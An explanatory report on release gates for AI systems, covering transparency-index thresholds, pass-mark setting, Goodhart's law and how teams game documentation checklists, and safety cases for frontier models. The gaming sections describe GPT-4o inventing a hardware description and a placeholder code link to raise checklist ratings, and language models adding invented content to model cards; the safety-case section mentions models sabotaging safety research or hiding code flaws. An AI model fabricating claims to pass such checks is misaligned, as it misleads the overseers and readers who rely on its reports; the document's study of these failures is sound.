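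The standard for earning a point changed too, becoming stricter in some cases and looser in others. In 2024 a developer could get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. But a developer that rents its computers can now get a point by stating that it does not have an energy figure and naming the company that does.

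Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. But readers cannot tell from a fall in a company's total how much of the decline came from such omissions.

With a fixed threshold of 50, five of the eight returning companies would have passed in 2024 (IBM, Meta, Writer, Mistral and Anthropic), but only two in 2025 (IBM and Writer). Anthropic's score fell from 51 to 46, and nobody could tell from the two scores alone whether the company had disclosed less or faced harder questions.

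Even an unchanged checklist would not have kept scores comparable between editions. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, yet the average score rose from 37 to 58 in seven months. The main change in method was that companies submitted reports in 2024, whereas researchers had searched for public information in 2023. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, newly disclosed information added 14.2 points to the average.

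#### Versioned and relative lines

The gatekeeper can deal with this by tying each threshold to a version, such as "50 on the 2024 indicators". When a new version comes out, the gatekeeper scores a set of documents under both and looks for the new score that matches the old threshold. This is fair to developers, who know in advance which checklist applies, but it requires scoring each document twice. Staying on the old version takes less work but leaves newer subjects unscored. For example, the 2024 indicators did not cover how developers generate synthetic training data.

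A relative threshold, such as the average or the median, shifts with the scores of the companies assessed. A buyer who required an above-average score in 2025 would have accepted five companies and rejected Amazon, whose 39 was just below the average of 40.7. If IBM had not taken part, the average would have been 36.2 and Amazon would have passed with the same documents. A relative threshold also falls when everyone discloses less. The median score fell from 57 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, so a threshold set at the median would have dropped by 22 points in a year when, according to the index team, transparency got worse. Some developers will also always fail a relative threshold, even if every developer's documents are excellent.

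Relative thresholds make sense for prizes and rankings, but a versioned threshold is better for a release gate, despite the extra work. The gate is meant to check whether this system's documents are sufficient, which doesn't depend on other companies' documents.

### How examiners set a pass mark

Testing bodies have faced this problem for decades. A medical licensing exam also produces a score with no natural dividing point, and examiners still have to decide who may practise. One widely used approach is the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. It works like this:

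1. The testing body assembles a panel of experts in the job.
2. The panel agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone just barely competent enough to pass.
3. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly.
4. Each panellist's estimates add up to the score they would expect from the borderline candidate. The average of those totals is the pass mark.

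Many testing bodies add a round of discussion, or show the panel how real candidates did on each question, before the panellists give their final estimates.

The hospital company could ask five family doctors to imagine a model card that is just good enough for them to use the summariser responsibly. For each of the fifty items, they would estimate the chance that such a card includes it. They might give a 100% chance that it reports the error rate on allergies and a 10% chance that it reports the energy used in training. Adding up each doctor's estimates gives the number of items that doctor expects on the card. Suppose the totals are 33, 36, 38, 41 and 42. The average is 38 out of 50, so the pass mark would be 76 out of 100. Because the doctors' totals vary, the pass mark has a standard error of about three points, and a different panel might well have set it at 73 or 79.

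Having a panel of doctors set the threshold could work when the gate is meant to inform readers, because doctors know what information they need. It would also leave a record of who set the threshold, for which readers and why, which a round number like 75 lacks. If the gate is meant to secure safety, the panel would have to know what the documentation of a barely safe system looks like, and there is little evidence about that.

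Exams also differ from checklists in that their questions are a sample of a much larger body of knowledge, so it matters little which ones a candidate gets wrong. But an item missing from a model card may be the only place where a doctor could have learned that the model drops allergies. Developers also choose what to leave out, so unlike exam candidates they can choose where to lose marks. An Angoff panel would therefore produce a compensatory pass mark with all the weaknesses of the *Atlas* example, unless the company also used the item-by-item estimates. Any item that every panellist puts at or near 100% would make a good hard block.

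The panel could also judge whole cards. If the doctors sorted sixty real cards into adequate and inadequate, the company could look for the score that best divided the two groups. If the groups' scores overlapped heavily, no threshold on the company's checklist would separate them well. Breck and colleagues made a similar comparison for a number of systems inside Google and found that their rubric's score bands generally matched what people already thought of those systems.

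### The cost of each mistake

The threshold should also depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. If the hospital company wrongly passes a summariser, a patient may get a drug they are allergic to. If it wrongly blocks one, doctors go on reading long letters themselves for a few more weeks. But when the blocked release is an update that fixes the allergy problem, the delay is dangerous because the old version stays in use.

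Releasing a system is the better choice if

chance it is unsound × cost of a wrong pass < chance it is sound × cost of a wrong block

In the earlier invented example, 78% of the systems that passed were sound, or about 3.5 sound systems for every unsound one. A pass alone would then justify release only if releasing an unsound system did less than 3.5 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. For a tool that can omit allergies, most people would put that ratio far higher, so a pass alone would not be enough.

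Zeloni and colleagues simulated the trade-off for their own gate, which compares a new version's test results with the old one's. The simulated new versions were worse, unchanged or better. The simple rule promotes a new version if its pass rate is no more than three points below the old one's. The stricter rule estimates the probability that the new version is really worse and sends it to review if that probability is 40% or more.

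| | Simple rule, 20 test cases | Stricter rule, 20 test cases | Simple rule, 200 test cases | Stricter rule, 200 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse versions promoted | 41.8% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Unchanged versions not promoted | 40.3% | 48.6% | 17.9% | 23.8% |
| Better versions not promoted | 23.3% | 28.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With the same number of test cases, the stricter rule lets through fewer bad versions but delays more harmless ones. Suppose a company considers 1,000 new versions, of which 100 are worse and 900 are unchanged, and runs 200 test cases on each. The stricter rule would stop about 7 more bad versions and delay about 53 more harmless ones. It is worth using if one bad release costs more than about 7.5 times as much as one unnecessary delay. That is probably the case, because most of the delays are cheap manual reviews.

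Increasing the number of test cases from 20 to 200 reduced every kind of mistake in the table. For a transparency gate, steps such as adding a second scorer or searching more carefully for documents can also improve the evidence, and they may help more than a long debate about whether the threshold should be 70 or 75.

#### Stricter lines for riskier systems

The gate could be stricter for systems that would do more harm if they were wrongly passed. Zeloni and colleagues let each client decide how large a decline matters, and Bousetouane blocks agents that are not capable enough for the risk level of their job. The hospital company might require a score of 60 for a tool that summarises staff meetings and 75 for one that summarises discharge letters.

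Somebody then has to assign the risk levels, and a team that wants to ship has a reason to argue for a lower one. Under Canada's impact levels, a small change in a questionnaire score can remove a safeguard. A higher threshold may also fail to address the added risk, because the discharge-letter tool could earn the extra 15 points from items on its energy use and release history. It would be more sensible to keep the same threshold for both tools and add blocking items for the riskier one, such as the error rate for allergies and the results on children's letters.

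### The case for a rough line in public

None of this produces a number that is correct in the way the 15-second rule is. Taken literally, the third premise fails for the existing metrics, because there is no known score at which disclosure becomes sufficient. But a threshold can be useful without marking a real boundary. A speed limit of 30 doesn't mark the exact speed at which a road becomes dangerous, but drivers are still better off with a posted limit than with a police officer judging each car individually.

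A company without a stated threshold still has to decide which documents are good enough, and it will often decide the day before a launch, when a manager has strong reasons to accept a sparse model card. A threshold set in advance holds every team to the same standard and makes exceptions visible. If it is public, doctors and patient groups can object that it is too low or based on the wrong items.

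A threshold has to be published with a statement of its precision. The hospital company could publish the checklist version, its reason for choosing 75, the few items whose absence blocks release, and a hold band around 75 as wide as the scoring error. With a band of 6.4 points either way, any card scoring between 69 and 81 would go to a second reviewer. The summariser's card scored 78, so the company would not have released the summariser on that score alone.

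## Raising the score without improving the system

Suppose the card for the discharge-letter summariser had scored 74, one point below the line. The team has a launch date and needs one more item, which it could get in four ways:

- disclose something real and new, such as an error rate on children's letters that it had measured but left out;
- write something empty, such as "performance may vary between patient groups";
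- write something false, such as an error rate that nobody measured;
- have another model or version scored, for instance by submitting the fuller card from last year's release.

Each of these raises the score to 76. Only the first gives doctors any information about the model they will use. The model still omits as many allergies as it did at 74, so none of them makes it safer. The fourth premise of the case for gates is that the score keeps its meaning once release depends on it. Whether that is true depends on how teams get their extra points.

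No frontier developer appears to have tied releases to a transparency score, so the nearest evidence comes from the Stanford index. A low rank there is embarrassing but doesn't block a release, so companies have less reason to chase points than a team whose release depends on its score.

### Where the index's extra points came from

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Much of this information was substantial. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. Its score rose from 25 to 75, even though Jurassic-2 was the model assessed in both editions. According to the index, new information earned roughly half of the 75 points, so about a dozen of the extra points probably came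 from facts that were already public. The public learned a lot about Jurassic-2, but the higher score is not evidence that the model improved.

OpenAI gained one point, again for the same model, GPT-4. Its only new disclosure was that it could not detect GPT-4's output and had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Teachers would want to know this, but OpenAI earned the point by admitting that it lacked a safeguard.

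Some real disclosures take almost no effort. The average score for data labour (the people who write and label training data) rose from 17% to 50%. Three of the 14 developers had stated that they used no outside labour, and the other 11 averaged 36%. For the overall average to reach 50%, each of the three must have earned nearly all of the seven available points ((3 × 100 + 11 × 36) ÷ 14 ≈ 50), so a developer could earn about seven points by truthfully stating in one sentence that it used no outside labour.

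The scoring rules were also lenient. In the first two editions, scorers usually rounded half-points up, and they gave developers points for explicitly stating that they did not share the information. This is defensible because a reader who knows that a company withholds a figure can stop looking for it. But a team with a score of 74 could raise it by writing such a statement, which takes a minute. The scorers did not apply this rule consistently. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, explained that copyright law required it to delete its training data after use, and it got no points for data access. The 2024 paper does not report how many points came from these rules, so readers can't subtract them.

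#### The 2025 tightening

Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter for 2025. A company no longer earns the point for listing capabilities if it uses a phrase as vague as "text generation", and seven of the 13 companies met this new rule. The average score for the capabilities section fell from 89% to 40%, partly because no company adequately answered a new question about how far the training data overlaps with the test data. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, a company must now release its code and prompts.

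The new credit for naming the company that holds a missing figure is more lenient. If a contract forbids disclosure, the scorers generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. This is fair to a company that can't get the figure, and buyers learn whom to ask. But they still don't have the figure, and under a release gate a developer could earn points by signing a confidentiality clause. There is no sign that any company did this for the index.

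Companies initially had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Scores rose as a result, by 9.71 points on average and by up to 19. The gains came from both new disclosure and clarification, but Wan and colleagues do not report how much came from each. A few changes came from their own efforts to apply the criteria consistently.

A company running a gate could do better by keeping the first draft of every card. If a reviewer records whether each added point came from a new fact, a clarification or a change of wording, the company will know why a score rose from 74 to 76.

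### Choosing what to submit

In 2024 the index team told each company to choose its flagship model for assessment by weighing the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. The team could not check these choices and warned that a developer might pick its most transparent model. Microsoft, for example, submitted Phi-2, a small model with downloadable weights. In 2025 companies chose in consultation with the team.

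It is hard to tell how much the choice of model affects a score. The group that includes Hugging Face gained 32 points in 2024, when its model changed from BLOOMZ to StarCoder, but two of its partners also changed. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 in 2025, when its entry was a model without downloadable weights, but the questions and the way its report was compiled had also changed. Neither case shows that a company chose its model to get a higher score.

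A release gate applies to every product, so a team can't submit only its best-documented model, but it can submit an old card with a new version. Suppose version 1 of the summariser had an accurate card that scored 78, and the team then retrains the model on letters from a different hospital. The old card still scores 78, but its error rates were measured on the model being replaced. The company could require each card to carry a digital fingerprint of the trained model and reject any card that doesn't match. That would stop accidental reuse, but a team could still paste the old results into a card with the new fingerprint.

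### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It starts with a case that has the same form as a release gate, in which a regulator cares about a goal G, can see only a measure M, and admits whatever scores at least a threshold c on M.

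In the **regressional** case, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for positive noise. This happens with any imperfect measure, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the true scores of a company's cards average 65 with a standard deviation of 8, and scoring error has a standard deviation of 3.3, the earlier estimate for a fifty-item checklist. The best estimate of the true score for a card that scored 78 is then 65 + 13 × 8² ÷ (8² + 3.3²), or about 76.

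In the **extremal** case, the relationship between M and G held over the range where people observed it but fails outside it. Raising a card's score from 40 to 70 may make it more useful to doctors, while raising it from 90 to 100 may make it so long that they stop reading it.

**Causal.** The regulator changes M without changing whatever linked it to G. Careful teams may write fuller cards because they have more to report. If the company hires a technical writer for every team, all the cards become fuller, but the teams are no more careful.

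A measure can fail in an adversarial way when people with their own goals respond to it. One form is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A release gate creates a similar incentive by giving a team that wants to ship a reason to raise its score.

The first two kinds would affect a gate even if every team were honest. The company can reduce them with better scoring and a sensible threshold, but the adversarial kind gets worse as more depends on the result.

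El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. A gate could do harm in a simpler way, if a team spends time on its card that it would otherwise have spent on testing.

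### When a threshold rewards only writing

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse how people divide their time when someone is scoring them. The model has four parts:

1. A person has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several activities.
2. Each activity raises one or more visible features, at its own rate and with diminishing returns.
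3. The evaluator sees the features, not the effort, and combines them into a score.
4. The person divides the effort so as to get the highest score.

The evaluator wants people to do particular activities, such as studying rather than cheating. In the model, nobody puts effort into an activity if some mix of other activities would raise every feature at least as much for less total effort.

The model assumes that some extra effort always raises the score. With a release gate, a team gains nothing from points above the threshold, so it is more realistic to assume that the team tries to pass in as few hours as possible.

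Take a card with 30 of the fifty items, which scores 60. The team needs eight more items to pass at 75. It can fill an item by writing, which takes an hour, or by running a test and reporting the result, which takes four. If the reviewer accepts either kind of answer for every item, these are the costs:

| Threshold | Items needed | Hours if the team only writes | Hours if it tests for every item |
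|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 85 | 13 | 13 | 52 |
| 95 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

The team will write rather than test at every threshold, so a stricter gate only produces more writing. Testing would be worthwhile only if the company gave a tested item more than four times as many points as a written one and the reviewer could tell them apart.

The result changes if writing can't fill every gap. Suppose only five of the missing items can be answered from a desk, and the others ask for test results that the reviewer will not accept without the data. Five hours of writing now brings the card to 70. To pass at 75, the team has to run three tests, which takes another 12 hours. At a threshold of 70 it would run none. When writing is the cheaper way to earn a point, a threshold rewards only writing if

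starting score + points available from writing alone ≥ threshold

By this rule, a company that wants more testing should first look at which items a team can fill in without running any tests, and then discuss the threshold.

#### Adding a second measure

Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that an evaluator can sometimes get the desired effort even when every feature has a quicker shortcut. In their example, a teacher grades homework and a test. An hour of cheating on the test raises the test result by 3 units, an hour of copying answers raises the homework result by 3, and an hour of studying raises both by 2. With the right weights on the two results, a student does best by only studying, because studying improves both at once.

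The hospital company could add a second requirement, that the model reach a set score on letters chosen by the reviewer. Suppose the model needs 32 more points on this check. The team now has three activities:

| One hour of | Points on the card | Points on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | 0 |
| Drilling the model on letters it expects in the check | 0 | 5 |
| Testing the model and fixing what goes wrong | 0.5 | 4 |

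Using only the shortcuts, the team needs 8 hours of writing and 6.4 hours of drilling, or 14.4 hours in total. If it tests for 8 hours instead of drilling, it gains all 32 points on the check and fills two items on the card, which leaves 6 hours of writing and brings the total to 14 hours. Even a team that cares only about shipping will therefore test.

The margin is small. If the team knew which letters the reviewer would use, drilling might earn 8 points an hour. The shortcuts would then take 12 hours, and the team would stop testing. The company should therefore use new letters for each release. Keeping the scoring rule secret would be less reliable because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note, people can work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

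#### Can writing lead to testing?

Writing a card surely does sometimes prompt a team to run a missing test, so defenders of gates can reply that the two activities aren't really separate. But the index results suggest that companies mostly give the answers that take the least work. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five published tests for unintentional harms, such as bias, and four for deliberate misuse. In 2025, eight of 13 listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three published evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

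These counts can't show what the companies would have done without an index, and some may have run tests they kept private. A stronger test of the reply would follow the same people before and after they learned from a checklist what was missing.

### An experiment with a checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. Its 15 questions include whether the paper reports error bars, describes the computers used and provides the code. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification.

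*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that used GPT-4 to compare each checklist answer with the paper and rate the answer as fine or in need of improvement. Authors made 234 voluntary submissions to it before the 2024 conference. Reviewers never saw the ratings, so authors had little reason to cheat.

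In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 of them they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Authors changed an answer in 22 of the 40 cases, usually only one. Three changed "no" to "yes" on error bars, which could mean that they had calculated them in the meantime.

The survey answers fit this pattern. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned better justifications on the checklist, and six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. Two authors planned to correct a wrong answer. So the feedback prompted some real improvements, but more often it led authors to write more on the checklist itself, even though the ratings had no consequences. The assistant may have encouraged this by asking every author to improve at least eight of the 15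 answers.

#### Cheating on purpose

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an author could get better ratings without improving the paper:

1. They gave the justifications to a second model, GPT-4o, and told it to improve them without changing the paper.
2. The assistant rated the new versions. GPT-4o read the feedback and tried again, for three rounds in all, the same number of attempts that authors had.
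3. GPT-4o kept its highest-rated version for each question.
4. The assistant rated these versions again, three times for each of the 234 submissions, and the researchers compared the results with ratings of the original justifications.

The last step matters because the best of three attempts may have been rated highly by luck, and fresh ratings remove that advantage. Average ratings still rose on 14 of the 15 questions. When the researchers read the new justifications, they found that the assistant had passed a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or the original answers, and a placeholder web address in place of a link to the code.

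A better scorer would catch some of this. The assistant read only text, and a program that opened the web address would have found no code there. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, which helps cheats as well as scorers. But an invented hardware description need not contradict anything in the paper, so even a careful scorer could accept it. The assistant could also compare the answers with the full paper, whereas someone scoring a model card may have only the card.

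The feedback also made cheating easier. A company that shows teams their draft scores gives them the same help, so it has a reason to limit the number of attempts and have a different reviewer do the final scoring.

#### Would the law deter false claims?

A company that invents an error rate takes a legal risk that a conference author does not. The size of the risk depends on what the statement is about and who checks it. California's SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which would not cover a made-up allergy figure. Canadian departments earn mitigation points for self-reported answers.

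Even where false statements are banned, the penalty may be too small to deter them. If the chance of being caught were 5% and the fine $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, the expected fine would be $50,000. A large developer could easily earn more than that by releasing a model a day earlier. Fabrication is probably still uncommon at large companies, because it could damage their reputations and they would have difficulty finding an employee willing to sign a false statement.

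Legal risk does much less to deter empty statements. "Performance may vary between patient groups" is true of almost any model, and no court would punish it. A lawyer who reviews a card before release may even replace a specific claim with a vague one. The law can also discourage honest disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because admitting a risk could help someone sue them.

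#### Would outsiders expose them?

Outsiders can also contradict a published claim, and fear of this should deter some developers from making false ones. The deterrent works best for specific claims about things that outsiders can measure. In 2024 the developer Writer reported training its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days, using 910,000 processor-hours. Running continuously, those processors would have used about 1.8 million hours, twice the reported figure. There may be an innocent explanation, but anyone can find the discrepancy from the published figures and ask about it.

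Most safety claims are harder to check. In the 2025 index, no company released what outsiders would need to repeat its tests of its model's built-in safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is. Outsiders who find a false claim usually find it after release, when the gate can no longer block the model.

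### Cards written by language models

A language model can now fill in an entire card. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built a system that answers 31 questions about a model from its research paper and code repository. Human judges compared its cards, written with seven different language models, with cards written by people. Some of the results were:

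| Author of the card | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.92 | 6.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 |

The scores for the eight kinds of author add up to 36 on each measure, as the ranks from 1 to 8 would, so they appear to be average ranks, with 8 as the best. They show the order of the cards but not how much the cards differed. People ranked last on completeness and first on accuracy. A gate based on completeness would therefore have favored GPT-3.5's cards over the human ones, although the judges found GPT-3.5's less accurate.

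Claude 3 Opus ranked first on completeness and almost matched people on accuracy, so machine-written cards aren't necessarily bad. If the facts are already in a research paper, a program that copies them into the card helps readers. *MetaGAI*, a 2026 benchmark for machine-written cards, covers the same task on a larger scale.

When a model card lacks information, a language model used to rewrite it may invent some. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to rearrange 48 existing cards under standard headings, with instructions to add nothing and to write "Not available" where the original had no information. The model still put invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2%). The sections on intended users and on ethics had the most problems, in 15 of the 48 cards each. In ten cards, the model copied the template's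 description of the ethics section into that section. In another, it made broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not contain.

Toma and colleagues consider most of these additions vague, low-risk and easy to correct, which is reasonable for a tool that helps people tidy their documents. The additions are more serious when a release depends on a completeness score. If the hospital team's program filled two blank items with text like this, the card's score would rise from 74 to 78 without anyone on the team lying, and the team might not notice.

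They also had a language model write new cards for the same 48 models from their repository files. Other language models judged 54% of these cards to be entirely correct, and half of the rest had no more than one faulty subsection. The researchers did not check these judgments by hand. The new cards also had blank subsections, leaving 16 kinds blank more often than the originals did and 13 kinds less often.

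#### What cheap text does to the signal

A full card used to be some evidence of care because it was harder to produce for a team that hadn't done the work. Suppose a careful team can write one in 10 hours from its test records, while a careless team needs 40 because it has to piece together or invent what it never recorded. If each has 20 hours before launch, only the careful team passes. With a language model, the careful team might need one hour and the careless team three, so both would pass.

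The earlier invented example, with 70 sound systems and 30 unsound ones, gives a sense of the effect. Suppose that half of the teams that would have failed now pass with machine-written text:

- The pass rate for sound systems rises from 90% to 95%, so 66.5 pass on average.
- The pass rate for unsound systems rises from 60% to 80%, so 24 pass.
- About 73% of the systems that pass are sound, down from 78%.

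Without a gate the figure would be 70%, so the gate has lost more than half of its already modest value. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Toma and colleagues measured whether real scores lose value this way. The loss should be greatest for items that a paragraph of plausible prose can satisfy, and smallest for those that require a results file or the test data.

A company with a release gate could check its own records for gaming. If many final scores fall at 76 or 78 and hardly any at 72 or 74, teams are revising their documentation to reach the threshold. That alone doesn't prove gaming, because a team that honestly adds one missing fact also ends up just above the threshold. To tell the difference, the company would have to read what each team added after its first draft.

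## Safety cases as a basis for release

Instead of scoring a model card, a company could require the team to argue that its system is safe enough to release, with evidence for each step. Engineers call this argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

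A safety case applies to a particular system in a particular setting. A case for using the discharge-letter summariser in three city hospitals would not cover a rural clinic whose letters look different. The team would also have to revise the case if it retrained the model.

### How the argument fits together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer starts from a top claim, which is usually too broad to test, and works down to testable claims. The two main ways to do this are decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, and substitution, which replaces a claim with a more testable one. For example, "the model is bad at finding security weaknesses" could become "the model fails this set of tasks".

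Each step in the argument depends on an assumption. The parts have to cover the whole claim, and the tasks have to resemble real attacks. The author also lists defeaters, reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine.

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a small coding model that customers can build into their own software. The top claim in its safety case is that the model will not let someone without technical training attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The test results below are invented, but the structure and most of the doubts come from Goemans and colleagues.

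| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding and exploiting software weaknesses are the easiest routes to serious damage | Outside experts reviewed the list of possible attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| 2. The model is bad at finding weaknesses | It solves 3 of 40 tasks, and apprentices average 14 | The team may have picked tasks the model does badly on |
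| 3. The model is bad at exploiting them | It solves 2 of 40 tasks, and apprentices average 11 | Separate tasks may miss what the model can do by combining steps |
| 4. A model that fails these tasks would be little help in a real attack | Experts compared the tasks with past attacks | Real targets may differ from the practice ones |
| 5. The tests brought out the model's full ability | Testers gave it tools, trained it on similar tasks and tried many prompts | Attackers may have better training data |

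The top claim follows only if all five are true. A full case would also need a branch for new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. Goemans and colleagues propose that, for these, the developer monitor how people use the model, revise the case if a new threat appears, and have a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

#### One missing test

Now suppose the testers only typed questions into a chat window, and never gave the model tools or trained it on similar tasks. Sub-claim 5 then has no evidence.

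The results of 3 and 2 out of 40 are still true, but they no longer support the top claim. A customer could connect the model to software that runs its code, shows it the errors and lets it try again, and it might then solve 20 tasks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a method in which one unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported. The team would have to run the missing test or change the setting, for example by offering the model only in a chat window. If it restricted the model to a chat window, it would still need better evidence about what determined users could get from the model there.

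A transparency metric would treat the same documents differently. For example, a checklist might ask about ten items, worth ten points each: the intended uses, the setting, the attacks considered, the experts consulted, the tasks, the number of tasks, each of the two results, the comparison with people and the conditions of testing.

| What the team did and wrote | Checklist score | State of the argument |
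|---|---|---|
| Ran all the tests but forgot to list the intended uses | 90 | Intact, if the team has answered the doubts |
| Tested only in a chat window and did not mention it | 90 | Broken at sub-claim 5 |
| Tested only in a chat window and admitted it | 100 | Broken at sub-claim 5 |

The first two sets of documents get the same score, although only one has a gap that matters. The third gets full marks for reporting that the team never ran the test. Blocking release whenever testing with tools is missing would catch both bad cases, but the company would have to know beforehand that this test was essential, and writing out the safety argument is one way to find that out.

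### Where the idea came from

Three lines of work in 2024 brought safety cases to the most capable AI models. Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the safeguards prevent it from causing the harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
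- **Deference:** the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has good reason to trust.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched an early inability case, built around a list of dangerous capabilities and evidence that the model lacked them. They were careful not to claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases. Its staff helped write the cyber template and sketched a control case.

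In 2024 Goemans and colleagues chose to argue from inability because it was the simplest argument and the one most developers already relied on. It still suits a small coding model. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer of a leading model can hardly argue that the model is incapable of a cyberattack. The developer has to argue from safeguards instead, which is harder because people will keep trying to get around them.

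### Who writes the case and who judges it

Google's rule is the closest to a release gate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google's staff write a safety case, and the company releases the model externally only after an internal governance function judges the remaining risk acceptable. A model that stays below every level doesn't need a safety case, so whether one is required depends on the tests used to assess the model's capabilities.

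The framework does not name the people who make this judgement. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, they may take that into account, since Google's release would then add less risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

Anthropic's Risk Reports make a broader argument about all the models the company has on the market and some that it uses internally. One report examines eight ways in which a model with goals of its own could do damage, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in code. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it is adequate. Anthropic then informs the board and the Long-Term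 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from both only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant releases, so a release may have to wait for that approval but not for the next Risk Report.

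Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can fully replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. In one such review, METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

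A provider following the EU's Code of Practice makes a similar argument in its Safety and Security Model Report. It has to explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and list the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which are much like defeaters. It must send the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 working days later if it has already sent an interim version.

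| | Who writes the argument | Who judges it | Whether release waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Google's staff | A governance function inside Google | Yes, if the model has reached a critical level |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic's staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside comment in some cases | Not for the report |
| EU Model Report | The provider | The provider, and then the AI Office | For the provider's own judgement, but not for the AI Office's |

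Under all three, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its own argument is good enough. The AI Office can overrule that decision, but usually only once the model is on sale.

### How sure the argument makes anyone

A top claim such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" sounds certain, but the evidence for it never is. Suppose the coding team is 95% confident in each of its five sub-claims, and the sub-claims are independent. Its confidence that all five are true is

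0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Although the team is nearly sure of each step in the safety argument, there is a 23% chance that at least one step is wrong. This is the chance of a flaw in the argument, not of an attack, because the model might be harmless even if the argument fails.

Longer arguments do worse:

| Sub-claims, all needed and independent | Confidence in the top claim if each is at 95% | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
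|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

The 99.3% figure comes from Barrett and Fox's team, who worked through one small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim alone needed seven separate judgements. The team doubts that anyone could be 99.3% sure of any of them, and a complete case would need many more judgements.

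The sub-claims may not be independent either. If the same careless tester ran both sets of tasks, sub-claims 2 and 3 could easily be wrong together. Without assuming independence, the team can add the five 5% doubts to get a total of at most 25%, so its confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. That confidence could be as high as 95% if all five sub-claims were bound to be true or false together.

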